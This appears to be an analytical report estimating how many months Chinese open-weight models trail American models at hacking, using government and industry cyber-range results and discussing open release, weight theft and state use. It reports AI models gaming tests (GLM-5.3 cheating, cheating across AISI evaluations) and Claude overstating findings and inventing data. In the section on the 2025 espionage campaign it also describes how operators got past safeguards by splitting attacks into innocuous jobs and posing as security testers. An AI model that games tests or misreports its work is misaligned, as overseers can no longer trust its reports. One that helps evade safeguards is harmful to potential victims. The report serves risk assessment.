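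Small changes in how a model is set up for a test can noticeably affect its score. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short instruction from Z.ai that told the model how to lay out its answer. Without that instruction, scores were 5 to 10% lower. Hacking tests probably give a model more chances to lose points this way, because it has to use tools correctly over dozens or hundreds of steps.

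Practitioners' own results are often more favourable to Chinese models. In April, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) argued that Chinese models were no longer consistently inferior, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example. One practitioner who tried GLM-5.2 on a private set of tasks rated it above Opus 4.6 at security research, but found it got worse quickly as the text it had to track grew longer. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) described GLM-5.2 as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at working independently with tools. If that were also true of hacking, the lag would have been less than two months.

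That seems too short. On CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 trailed both models by 17 to 19 points on ExploitBench and by 9 to 31 on the puzzles, gaps that are hard to attribute to a slight lack of tuning. AISI repeated its comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, twenty times the original budget, and GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched the same American models as before. A shortage of tokens therefore doesn't explain the lag on short tasks, although better instructions or tools might reduce it.

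The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reached much the same conclusion as the two governments. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) puts the model in a similar range to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On short technical tasks, GLM-5.2 showed comparable depth but was less reliable.

Lower reliability may explain why practitioners think better of the model than testers do. An automated test counts every failed attempt, but an expert can run the model again, notice when it goes wrong and supply the missing step. Lawfare reports that vulnerability researchers are getting better at using open-weight models to find flaws, even though these models are weaker than the newest closed ones. It adds that attackers can't just ask such a model to carry out a whole campaign. The effective lag could be some weeks shorter than the official figures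 for an expert working alongside the model. The test scores are probably a better guide to what a novice can do by relying on the model for everything.

### Whether benchmarks flatter the follower

Benchmarks can also make a follower look better than it is. Most of the hacking tests, including ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, are public, so developers can train for them. Z.ai published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2 but advertised them for GLM-5.3. A developer that uses a test for marketing has more reason to prepare its models for it.

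An easy benchmark can hide a gap even if nobody has trained for it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6%. The model receives a description of each flaw and only has to write code that triggers a crash, although eWeek describes CyberGym as a test of detecting flaws. Epoch AI considers the test essentially saturated. About 5% of its 1,507 descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and the best models can nearly always produce some kind of crash. On ExploitBench, where there was more room to improve, Mythos 5 beat GLM-5.3 by almost 24 points.

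GLM-5.3 has also taken shortcuts in tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which the model broke its instructions. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that these tests were separate from Irregular's simulated attacks, so they don't cast doubt on the attacks the model completed. They do show why testers need to read the record of what a model did, because testers who checked only the final answer would mistake a shortcut for skill.

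Poor elicitation makes the measured lag too long, and easy or familiar tests make it too short. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct for it. But AISI, CAISI and Irregular used largely different tests, and all judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on short or mixed hacking tasks. The true lag at that level is unlikely to be as short as one month or as long as eight.

### Where the measurements run out

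The lag is easiest to measure on common tasks because many models can do some of them. A tester with 70 tasks of varied difficulty can usually find an older American model with a success rate similar to the Chinese model's, then calculate the lag from their release dates. Such matches are rarer on harder tests. In July, Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, which could show that it was behind, but not by how many months.

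Models are even harder to compare at finding unknown flaws in real software. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of open-ended research tasks on real targets, GLM-5.2 read the source code, built its own tools and investigated odd behaviour, but solved none of the tasks. No public benchmark is hard enough to rank the best models at finding flaws, so published scores can't show whether a Chinese model is two months or more than a year behind.

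What counts as a hard task also changes quickly. Full exploits for Chrome were beyond nearly every model in April, and by September an open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own. The four-to-five-month figure for exploit building became available only after a Chinese model had nearly caught up. There is no comparable figure yet for whatever the best American models have learned to do since then.

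Irregular also found that GLM-5.2 often got through the opening stages of a longer attack but failed to build on that progress in the later steps, which suggests that technique was not its main weakness.

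## The lag on complete attacks against simulated networks

AISI saw GLM-5.2 fail in much the same way on a cyber range. The model kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of a simulated attack, then stalled. It reached step 7 using slightly fewer tokens than any other model. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks, but on the range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

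### What a range adds to short tasks

Short tasks test skills one at a time. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. The attacker has to remember which passwords they have found and where those might work, notice when an approach has failed, and try another without losing the progress already made.

Small weaknesses add up over a long attack. If a model had one try at each step and succeeded 98% of the time, it would complete a 32-step attack about half the time. At 95% per step, it would complete only about one attack in five. In practice a model can retry a failed step, but every retry uses some of its budget. Two models that perform almost equally on short tasks can therefore have very different completion rates on a simulated network.

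AISI's July comparison used The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. The range has about 20 machines across four subnets, and the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attacker starts by surveying the network and breaking into a website, then steals login details and moves from machine to machine. Later stages include working out what an unfamiliar program does and tampering with the system the company uses to build its software.

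According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model taking the test works in a loop, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. It has Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with standard hacking tools, and some extra software. When the record of its work grows too long, the set-up condenses it so the model can continue. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit on AISI's short tasks.

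### From step 11 to step 17

The table shows how far models got on The Last Ones with that budget.

| Model | Date | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | none |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best American models | July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

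DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2. It also did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best American hacking model at the time, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on this range. AISI's estimate of four to seven months is for the best open-weight model, and a typical one may be further behind. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on short tasks because it has only a few ranges.

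Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and was closer to the frontier. Its average of 17 steps is between the averages of Opus 4.6 from February and Mythos Preview from 7 April, which implies a lag of three to five months. Counting complete attacks gives a similar lag, because Kimi K3 finished the range once and came out a little over three months after Mythos Preview.

Yet UK AISI and CAISI were also right to judge Kimi K3 "significantly below" the best American models. The leaders' average had risen from 22 steps to 28.5 since April, so a lag of a few months meant a large gap in ability. The gap is probably larger than it appears from the step counts. TechInformed, a technology news site, points out that the steps are not equal units of work, and that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

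Some of the American improvement came between versions of the same model. In May 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also finished Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed Cooling Tower before, and the first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the ordinary office part of its network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but did not complete Cooling Tower.

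Chinese models also scored well behind Claude Mythos in a separate live-environment test by Booz Allen, an American consulting firm and defence contractor. Mythos scored 80, GPT-5.6 Sol 46, Kimi K3 38, GLM-5.2 37 and Claude Opus 4.8 36. Given a stolen employee login, Mythos took administrator control on every attempt, and it was the only model to break in from outside without a login. But the two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, scored about the same as Opus 4.8, which was only weeks older, so the size of the lag depends heavily on whether Mythos is included.

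Booz Allen also added cheap software to Claude Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th of 18 with a score of 13, and the result undermined the whole ranking, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. If extra tools can help a weak model that much, a range score measures the model together with its set-up, and an attacker with better tools could do more than the tests suggest.

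### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 on harder networks

The Last Ones was becoming too easy for the best models by the summer, and its network was weakly defended, so AISI built harder ranges. On 8 December 2026 it published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Mythos 5 on three of these ranges.

Doing Life simulates the network of a small company that follows baseline security guidance. Every machine runs real-time antivirus software, weaker login methods are disabled, and network traffic is cryptographically signed to make it harder to forge. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps.

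In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no login, and its only target is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. The machines have up-to-date patches and the accounts have fewer privileges, so an intruder gains less from taking over any one of them.

Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. The designers planted a route for an attacker to find in both versions of Doing Life but not in Zero Energy, where a security review found no known way in.

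Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives these results:

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Both models used the same tools and had up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the budget on The Last Ones. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as released and refused none of the tasks.

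The Chinese model came out slightly ahead, but ten attempts are far too few to show that it is better. If Mythos 5's true success rate on Doing Life were 40% and Kimi K3.1 Pro's only 20%, Kimi K3.1 Pro would still finish more often in about one in ten tests of ten attempts per model. The advanced range is even less informative, because there was only one success in 20 attempts, and two equally good models would have been equally likely to get it. The average steps are better evidence that the two are close, since every attempt contributes to them. AISI says only that the models performed "comparably", which seems right.

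Kimi K3.1 Pro completed four attacks on networks with antivirus and other basic protections, one of them from outside the network. It can do this without human help, and even if it is unreliable, someone with a list of targets may not need it to succeed every time.

### The lag under different dates

How many months separate the two models depends on which American model set the level and when Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as available. Moonshot first offered it on 23 October and published the weights in November. Epoch AI places Mythos 5's release on a Tuesday in June, and Faisal's figure of about four and a half months between the two releases points to 9 June. With that date, the calculation gives:

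| American model that set the level | Lag to first access, in months | Lag to published weights, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (about 9 June) | 4.5 | 5 to 6 |
| Mythos Preview (7 April) | 6.5 | 7 to 8 |

The lag should start when an American model first reached this level. Mythos 5 is the natural choice because AISI tested it on the same ranges, but Mythos Preview may have reached the level earlier. Epoch describes Mythos 5 as only a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks, and ten attempts would probably be too few to reveal a difference that small. The newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested in May was clearly better than the first, so that version might have been the first to reach the level. Counting from May, the lag to first access would be a little over five months.

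The lag could also be shorter than the table suggests, because Kimi K3.1 Pro might be somewhat better than Mythos 5 and level with an American model from later in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, but there are no published Doing Life results for it, so the two can't be compared.

Four and a half months is a reasonable estimate of Moonshot's lag as a developer, and the lag for downloadable weights was about a month longer.

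AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same while openly available models have become better at hacking. The lag of four and a half months falls within its July estimate of four to seven months, but that estimate combined results from short tasks and ranges. On ranges alone, GLM-5.2 had been almost seven months behind, so AISI's figures suggest that the lag on this kind of test shrank by about two months. If Mythos Preview is taken as the model that set the level, the lag hardly changed. Two comparisons, with different ranges and different Chinese developers, aren't enough to tell whether the lag shrank.

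The second half of AISI's conclusion has much better support than the first. In June the best open-weight model typically stalled a third of the way through an attack on a weakly defended network. By November anyone could download a model that sometimes finished an attack on a network with antivirus and signed traffic. The danger can still grow when the lag is constant, because open-weight models keep reaching the level the leaders had a few months before. They have now made a jump similar to the one Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring.

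### The American models that solved Zero Energy

A week before AISI published the Kimi K3.1 Pro results, it reported that two OpenAI models had done much better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use an attack path in a network whose designers had planned against likely threats.

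*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The newer model's median time was 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for the older one. Both formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its ranges before. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so members of the public should not get the same results from either one. Constantin mentions a misconfiguration as a further caveat.

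Chance can't account for the difference between these models and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A model that solved Zero Energy 70% of the time would have only about a 1% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12 failures rule out anything like the reliability of the OpenAI models. They don't rule out occasional success, since a model with a one-in-five chance of succeeding would fail 12 times in a row about 7% of the time.

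A pass-or-fail result can exaggerate a jump in ability, though. If one obstacle stops every attempt, a moderate improvement that gets a model past it can raise the success rate from zero to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a more gradual improvement. On the firm's multi-step attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 27%. On FrontierCyber, the open-ended tasks on real targets that GLM-5.2 could not solve, GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate on hard challenges from 17% to 39%, and neither OpenAI model solved any at the highest level. These are still very large gains for two models about eight weeks apart.

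AISI published its Zero Energy results long after one of the models came out, so the release dates matter for measuring the lag. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Barros, 2026, *What OpenAI Astra Means for Security Operations*), so an American model with this ability was already on the market when Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro seven weeks later. By 8 December, more than three months had passed without an open-weight model matching Astra's ability, unless one that AISI has not tested could already do so.

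The full lag is not yet known. If it is the usual four to seven months, a Chinese model will reach GPT-6 Astra's level on this range between January and April 2027, which would fit the British forecast that open-weight models will match today's best closed models during 2027. Chinese models took four and a half months to match Mythos 5, but that figure understates their distance from the best American models in December 2026, which could complete attacks that Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to complete in any of 12 attempts.

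### Networks where nobody fights back

Even the hardest of these ranges leaves out much of what stops real intruders. No person or automated system responds to the attack, and a model isn't penalized for setting off an alarm. On a real network, an early alarm might lead a security team to disconnect the machine or reset the stolen passwords, which would make the later steps impossible. The ranges also have no cloud services, where many companies now keep much of their data.

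These omissions matter most for claims about what a model could do to a particular company. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are good evidence that it can sometimes take over a small network with basic protections, a known weakness and nobody watching. They provide little evidence of whether it could do the same to a bank with a round-the-clock security team. The Zero Energy results remove one of the doubts for the OpenAI models, because there was no planted route to follow, but they don't show that either model could avoid detection.

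The missing defenders affect the lag less than the absolute results, since both models attacked the same undefended networks. But the measured lag would still be wrong if one model were much easier to detect than the other. Suppose Mythos 5 reaches step 20 with a few careful commands and Kimi K3.1 Pro gets there by trying everything. They would get the same score on the range, but a defended company would catch only Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which would show whether Chinese models are as close when stealth matters.

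Token budgets are another reason for caution. In April, the models were still making progress on The Last Ones when they reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a failed attempt sometimes meant only that the budget had run out, and an attacker could spend more. A fixed token limit also favours expensive models, because the same money buys more tokens from a cheaper one. The open-weight models in AISI's July study were much cheaper than the closed ones they matched, so the lag might be shorter if budgets were equal in dollars.

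Shortcuts like those GLM-5.3 took could distort the scores in the other direction. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

The December comparison also did not test exploit development, which had been Kimi K3's weak point on ExploitBench. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the new model's weights, possibly to limit its hacking skills. If it did, the cut was not enough to keep the model below Mythos 5 at attacking networks, perhaps because such attacks depend heavily on general skill with tools and long tasks.

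AISI used Kimi K3.1 Pro through an online service instead of running its own copy of the weights. AISI's statement that the June frontier is now openly available therefore assumes, probably correctly, that the downloadable model performs as well as the hosted one.

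## How a model's capability becomes available to attackers

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 did about equally well on AISI's simulated networks, but Kimi K3.1 Pro is easier for attackers to get and use. Anyone can download it, while Anthropic decides who may use Mythos 5. AISI had also switched off Mythos 5's safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. AISI's tests show that a capability exists, but who can use it, and how soon, depends on how people get access to the model.

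| Route | Who can take it | How soon | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | Anyone who can run the model or pay a host to run it | Once a developer has matched the frontier and published the weights | Nothing about copies already made |
| Misusing a closed service | Anyone who gets an account and gets past the safeguards | From the day the service opens | Block requests, ban users, withdraw the model |
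| Stealing the weights | Mainly states, perhaps insiders or the best criminal groups | Any time after training, even before an announcement | Very little once the thief has a copy |
| Using unreleased models from one's own country | The government of that country | Before the public gets the model | Refuse or set terms, if the law allows it |

An attacker who misuses or steals an American model doesn't have to wait for a Chinese developer to catch up.

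### Why an open release can't be undone

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service on 24 October, Beijing time. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Moonshot could have withdrawn the model until it published the weights. If it now deleted the files from Hugging Face, anyone who had already downloaded them could keep using and sharing them.

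De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists protections that stop working once the weights are public, including limits on each customer's use, identity checks, monitoring, and watermarks that identify a model's output. AISI adds that the developer can no longer improve the safeguards when someone finds a weakness. The developer of a closed model can change a filter for every user at once.

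An attacker who runs a private copy of a model also leaves investigators no usage records with the developer. A closed service records which account sent which requests, and Anthropic used its own monitoring to uncover the espionage campaign that used Claude in 2025. The lack of such records is one reason De Gregorio expects it to be harder to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model. The victim's network may still hold evidence of who was responsible.

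A company that hosts an open-weight model can monitor and ban its paying customers, but a banned customer can go to another host. Moonshot also attached its own licence to the model, according to the download page on Hugging Face. A licence may influence hosting companies but is unlikely to deter someone willing to break into a network.

The developer has to use its remaining options before release. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests or try to keep it from learning dangerous skills.

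Refusals have provided little protection so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and Martin reports that AISI did not have to modify it. The safeguards on its predecessor, Kimi K3, did not stop that model from attempting exploits or attacks either, according to TechInformed. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused short tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, but this barely hindered AISI. All these tests used simulated targets, so they don't show how the models would respond to every openly criminal request. Stronger refusals would probably not have helped for long, because people with the weights can remove such safeguards.

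### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot introduced its new Kimi model, it said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, mostly reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The company noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with this training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro: Near the Frontier, With Its Hacking Skills Deliberately Trimmed*, reports that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data from an earlier stage of training and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both for the open-weight release and kept the ordinary coding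 tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a build trained without the removal. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, a program that runs web code on servers, with the usual defences switched on. Each model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had to run code of its choosing on the target. The unfiltered build solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released model solved 81.0%.

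The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still succeeded on 81% of tasks. An attacker who allowed it more than three attempts might recover some of the difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still much better at these tasks than Kimi K3. If hacking skill comes largely from being very good at coding, as Interconnects guessed in April, removing the security material but keeping the coding tasks could have only a limited effect.

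Even the 9.5-point difference may be less reliable than it looks. Maier doesn't give the number of tasks, but the two percentages match 19 and 17 tasks solved out of 21. They also match 38 and 34 out of 42, or similar proportions of a much larger test. If there were only 21 tasks, the difference is just two tasks, which could easily be luck.

Outsiders can't settle this, because the test is internal and Moonshot published only the filtered model. They can measure how well that model builds exploits, but not how much better the unfiltered one would have done. Moonshot had some reason to present itself as responsible, but if it had invented the figure for that purpose, it would probably have chosen a bigger reduction.

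AISI's December result doesn't show whether the filtering worked either. AISI did not test exploit development, had no unfiltered build for comparison, and used the model through an online service that may not have run the filtered version. Even if the filtering worked as Moonshot says, the model might still have been able to attack simulated networks about as well as Mythos 5.

Moonshot defends the release by saying that open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This comparison of capabilities leaves out access. If filters on the closed models stop most attackers, a weaker open model can still give those attackers something new. Moonshot also argues that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

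### What an attack costs to run

AISI compared the cost per task of two open-weight models with that of the older closed models they matched on short tasks. The comparison includes only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Cost per short task | Cost of a range attempt with 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | about $46 |
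| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | about $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | $1.19 |

V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper per task than Opus 4.5. For $1,000, someone could run about 80 of these tasks on Opus 4.5 and more than 3,500 on V4-Pro. The lower price is especially useful to an attacker who can choose among many targets and needs only one to be vulnerable. GLM-5.2 was only about two and a half times cheaper than Opus 4.6, so open-weight models don't always have such a large price advantage.

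The comparison leaves out tasks that either model sometimes failed, so it doesn't show that V4-Pro is cheap for difficult work. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro cost very little but didn't get as far as GLM-5.2. AISI also used the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from what the computing actually costs.

According to Faisal, AISI's figure of about $42 per successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro is what AISI paid for the online service. It seems to cover only the attempts that worked. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on Doing Life, so if failed attempts cost the same, each success there cost about $140. On the harder version it succeeded in 1 of 10, so a success cost about $420. Failures could cost more, because a model that gets stuck may continue until it has used its whole budget. Even so, the price of computing would not stop many criminal groups, let alone a state.

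### Running the largest models privately

An attacker who pays for an online service is exposed to whoever runs it. To avoid that, the attacker has to run a private copy, which is far more demanding for a model of this size.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to about 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The model uses only about 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total, to produce each token, which makes it faster and cheaper to run than its size suggests. But it uses different parameters for different tokens, so it needs all of them in fast memory to run at a useful speed.

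An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the compressed model takes 18 chips. H100s normally come in servers of eight, so that means three servers, or 24 chips. The uncompressed version needs at least 70 chips, not far from Interconnects' guess of about 100 for a very large model. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes, and 问舟 considers it practically impossible to run the model on a single machine with consumer cards.

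In 2025, H100s commonly rented for $2 to $4 an hour each. At $3, the 24 chips would cost about $1,700 a day, and a group of 100 would cost about $7,200. Even at double that rate, a government or a rich criminal group could afford the 24 chips for weeks, though most hobbyists could not.

Renting 24 chips for a day costs as much as about 40 successful attacks through an online service, at $42 each. Running the model privately therefore makes financial sense only for someone who keeps the chips busy, though an attacker may pay extra for secrecy. Smaller models need far fewer chips. A model with 750 billion parameters, the size of Z.ai's GLM-5.4, would fit on a single eight-chip server when compressed, which would cost less than $600 a day to rent.

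### Misusing a closed service

An attacker who uses a closed model needs no chips and gets the newest public version on release day, but has to get past its safeguards. The Decoder judges that the hacking abilities AISI found in American models with their safeguards off are nearly impossible to reach through public interfaces.

The distillation campaigns against Anthropic show that a determined group can get thousands of accounts. They are weaker evidence that such a group can get help with attacks, because an attacker may need the answers that the filters are meant to stop. The 2025 espionage campaign shows that safeguards can fail, but Anthropic could still ban the accounts it found.

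A developer can also tighten the rules after releasing a model. On 8 December 2026 Anthropic announced that it would no longer let any customer use Claude to research ways of breaking encryption. Martin reports that the announcement followed accounts that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, had pressed AI companies to curb such research. Moonshot could adopt the same rule for its own service, but could not impose it on people who had already downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

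### The American order of June 2026

The American government has used this kind of control much more drastically once. On 12 June 2026, within days of the release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it issued an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, citing national security concerns.

According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the export controls applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

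Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The order had lasted 18 days.

The order shows how quickly a government can shut off a closed model, but it affected only authorised users. It could not stop a Chinese developer from building a comparable model and publishing the weights, or a thief from using a stolen copy. It also did not restrict the American government's own use. Suspending foreign employees might have made theft by an insider slightly harder, but would not have stopped an American insider or an outside hacker.

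If the order had stayed in force, foreign attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro in November and got similar results on simulated networks. The order would have delayed that capability by at most about five months, and only for foreigners who could otherwise have got past Anthropic's safeguards.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. As with an open release, the developer can't take the copy back. But a state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret, so a theft may give the capability to only one government.

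The most detailed public forecast is *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario about how AI might develop. It adapts a scale from RAND, an American research institute, that rates a company's security by the strongest attacker it can withstand. To reach a level, a company must have a 95% chance of preventing that level's attacker from stealing its best model's weights within two months.

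| Level | Attacker | Typical team | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Leading criminal groups, insiders, industrial spies | About 10 people | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by state intelligence services | About 100 people | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people | Up to $1 billion |

Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, below the level of every attacker in the table, and thought Google might be at level 3. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees at each leading company could work with the weights, and forecast that American companies would reach level 3 in 2026. That level would still not protect them reliably against an intelligence service.

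Theft is hard to prevent partly because attackers can copy even a huge file over a slow connection. American companies don't usually publish the size of their models, but one as large as the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 60 days to copy at about 2 megabits per second, which is slower than most home internet connections. Dean therefore considers restricting the connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching level 3.

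In April 2025, Dean predicted that China would steal the leading American model in early 2027. No theft of a frontier model's weights seems to be publicly known. Dean also expected China to start merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were still releasing rival models that autumn. Dean's estimate that Chinese models would trail American ones by about six months was more accurate.

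A spy could also steal the methods used to train a model. Dean thinks this is much harder to prevent, because the most valuable ideas might fill a page or less and an employee could memorise them. Stolen methods could help Chinese developers match an American model sooner, though they would not give China the finished model.

### Governments and their own developers

A government may be able to get a model from a company in its own country instead of stealing it. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the public knew about it, and a government working with the company could in principle have had it just as early. An American company can refuse to do such work or set conditions on it, though this risks a dispute with the government. A Chinese company is less able to refuse, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist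 state intelligence work.

The published lags therefore probably overstate the Chinese government's delay by at least a few weeks. Its hackers could use a closed model such as Qwen4-Max, or a version that a developer never releases. Moonshot's figures show that it had a build of Kimi K3.1 Pro that scored higher on its exploit test than the one it released. There is no public evidence that Moonshot has given that build to the Chinese government.

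## Use by state intelligence and military services

In September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used an AI model to do most of the work of breaking into several organisations. No model could complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on its own until Mythos Preview did so seven months later. The group didn't need that capability because its own people chose the targets, built the software around the model and decided when to move to the next stage.

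Published estimates of the lag mostly compare models working without human help, so they are a poor guide to what a capable state can do. Skilled staff can take over at the steps where a model fails. A state may also hold a stock of zero-days, flaws that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. Kimi K3's failure to build a full exploit for Chrome would matter little to a service that already had one. A capable state can also get early access to domestic models and misuse foreign ones. But it gains less from AI than a beginner does, because it could already do most of the same hacking, though more slowly and against fewer targets at once.

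### The 2025 campaign that used Claude

The fullest public account of state hackers using AI is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the operation, by a group it calls GTG-1002, in mid-September, spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts, and published its findings in November. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

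The operators used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run commands and use other software. They built a framework that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a machine or testing a password, and handed these to separate copies of Claude. On its own, each job looked like ordinary technical work. The operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms testing defences.

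A person began each attack by entering a target. Claude mapped the target's network, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code and tested it, then stopped for a person to approve the break-in. After that it collected passwords and worked out which systems they opened. People also had to approve the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network, and had to decide which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, too many for people to have typed.

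Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical, hands-on work in the attacks. That figure is weak evidence of how much the operation depended on the people who designed the framework and picked the targets, so it doesn't show that a group with a tenth of the skill could have run it.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means about five, the group got into one target in six. Nobody has published a comparison with what the same people would have achieved without AI, so it's hard to say whether that rate is good or bad. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down, because they had to check everything it claimed to have found. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, claiming to have passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery.

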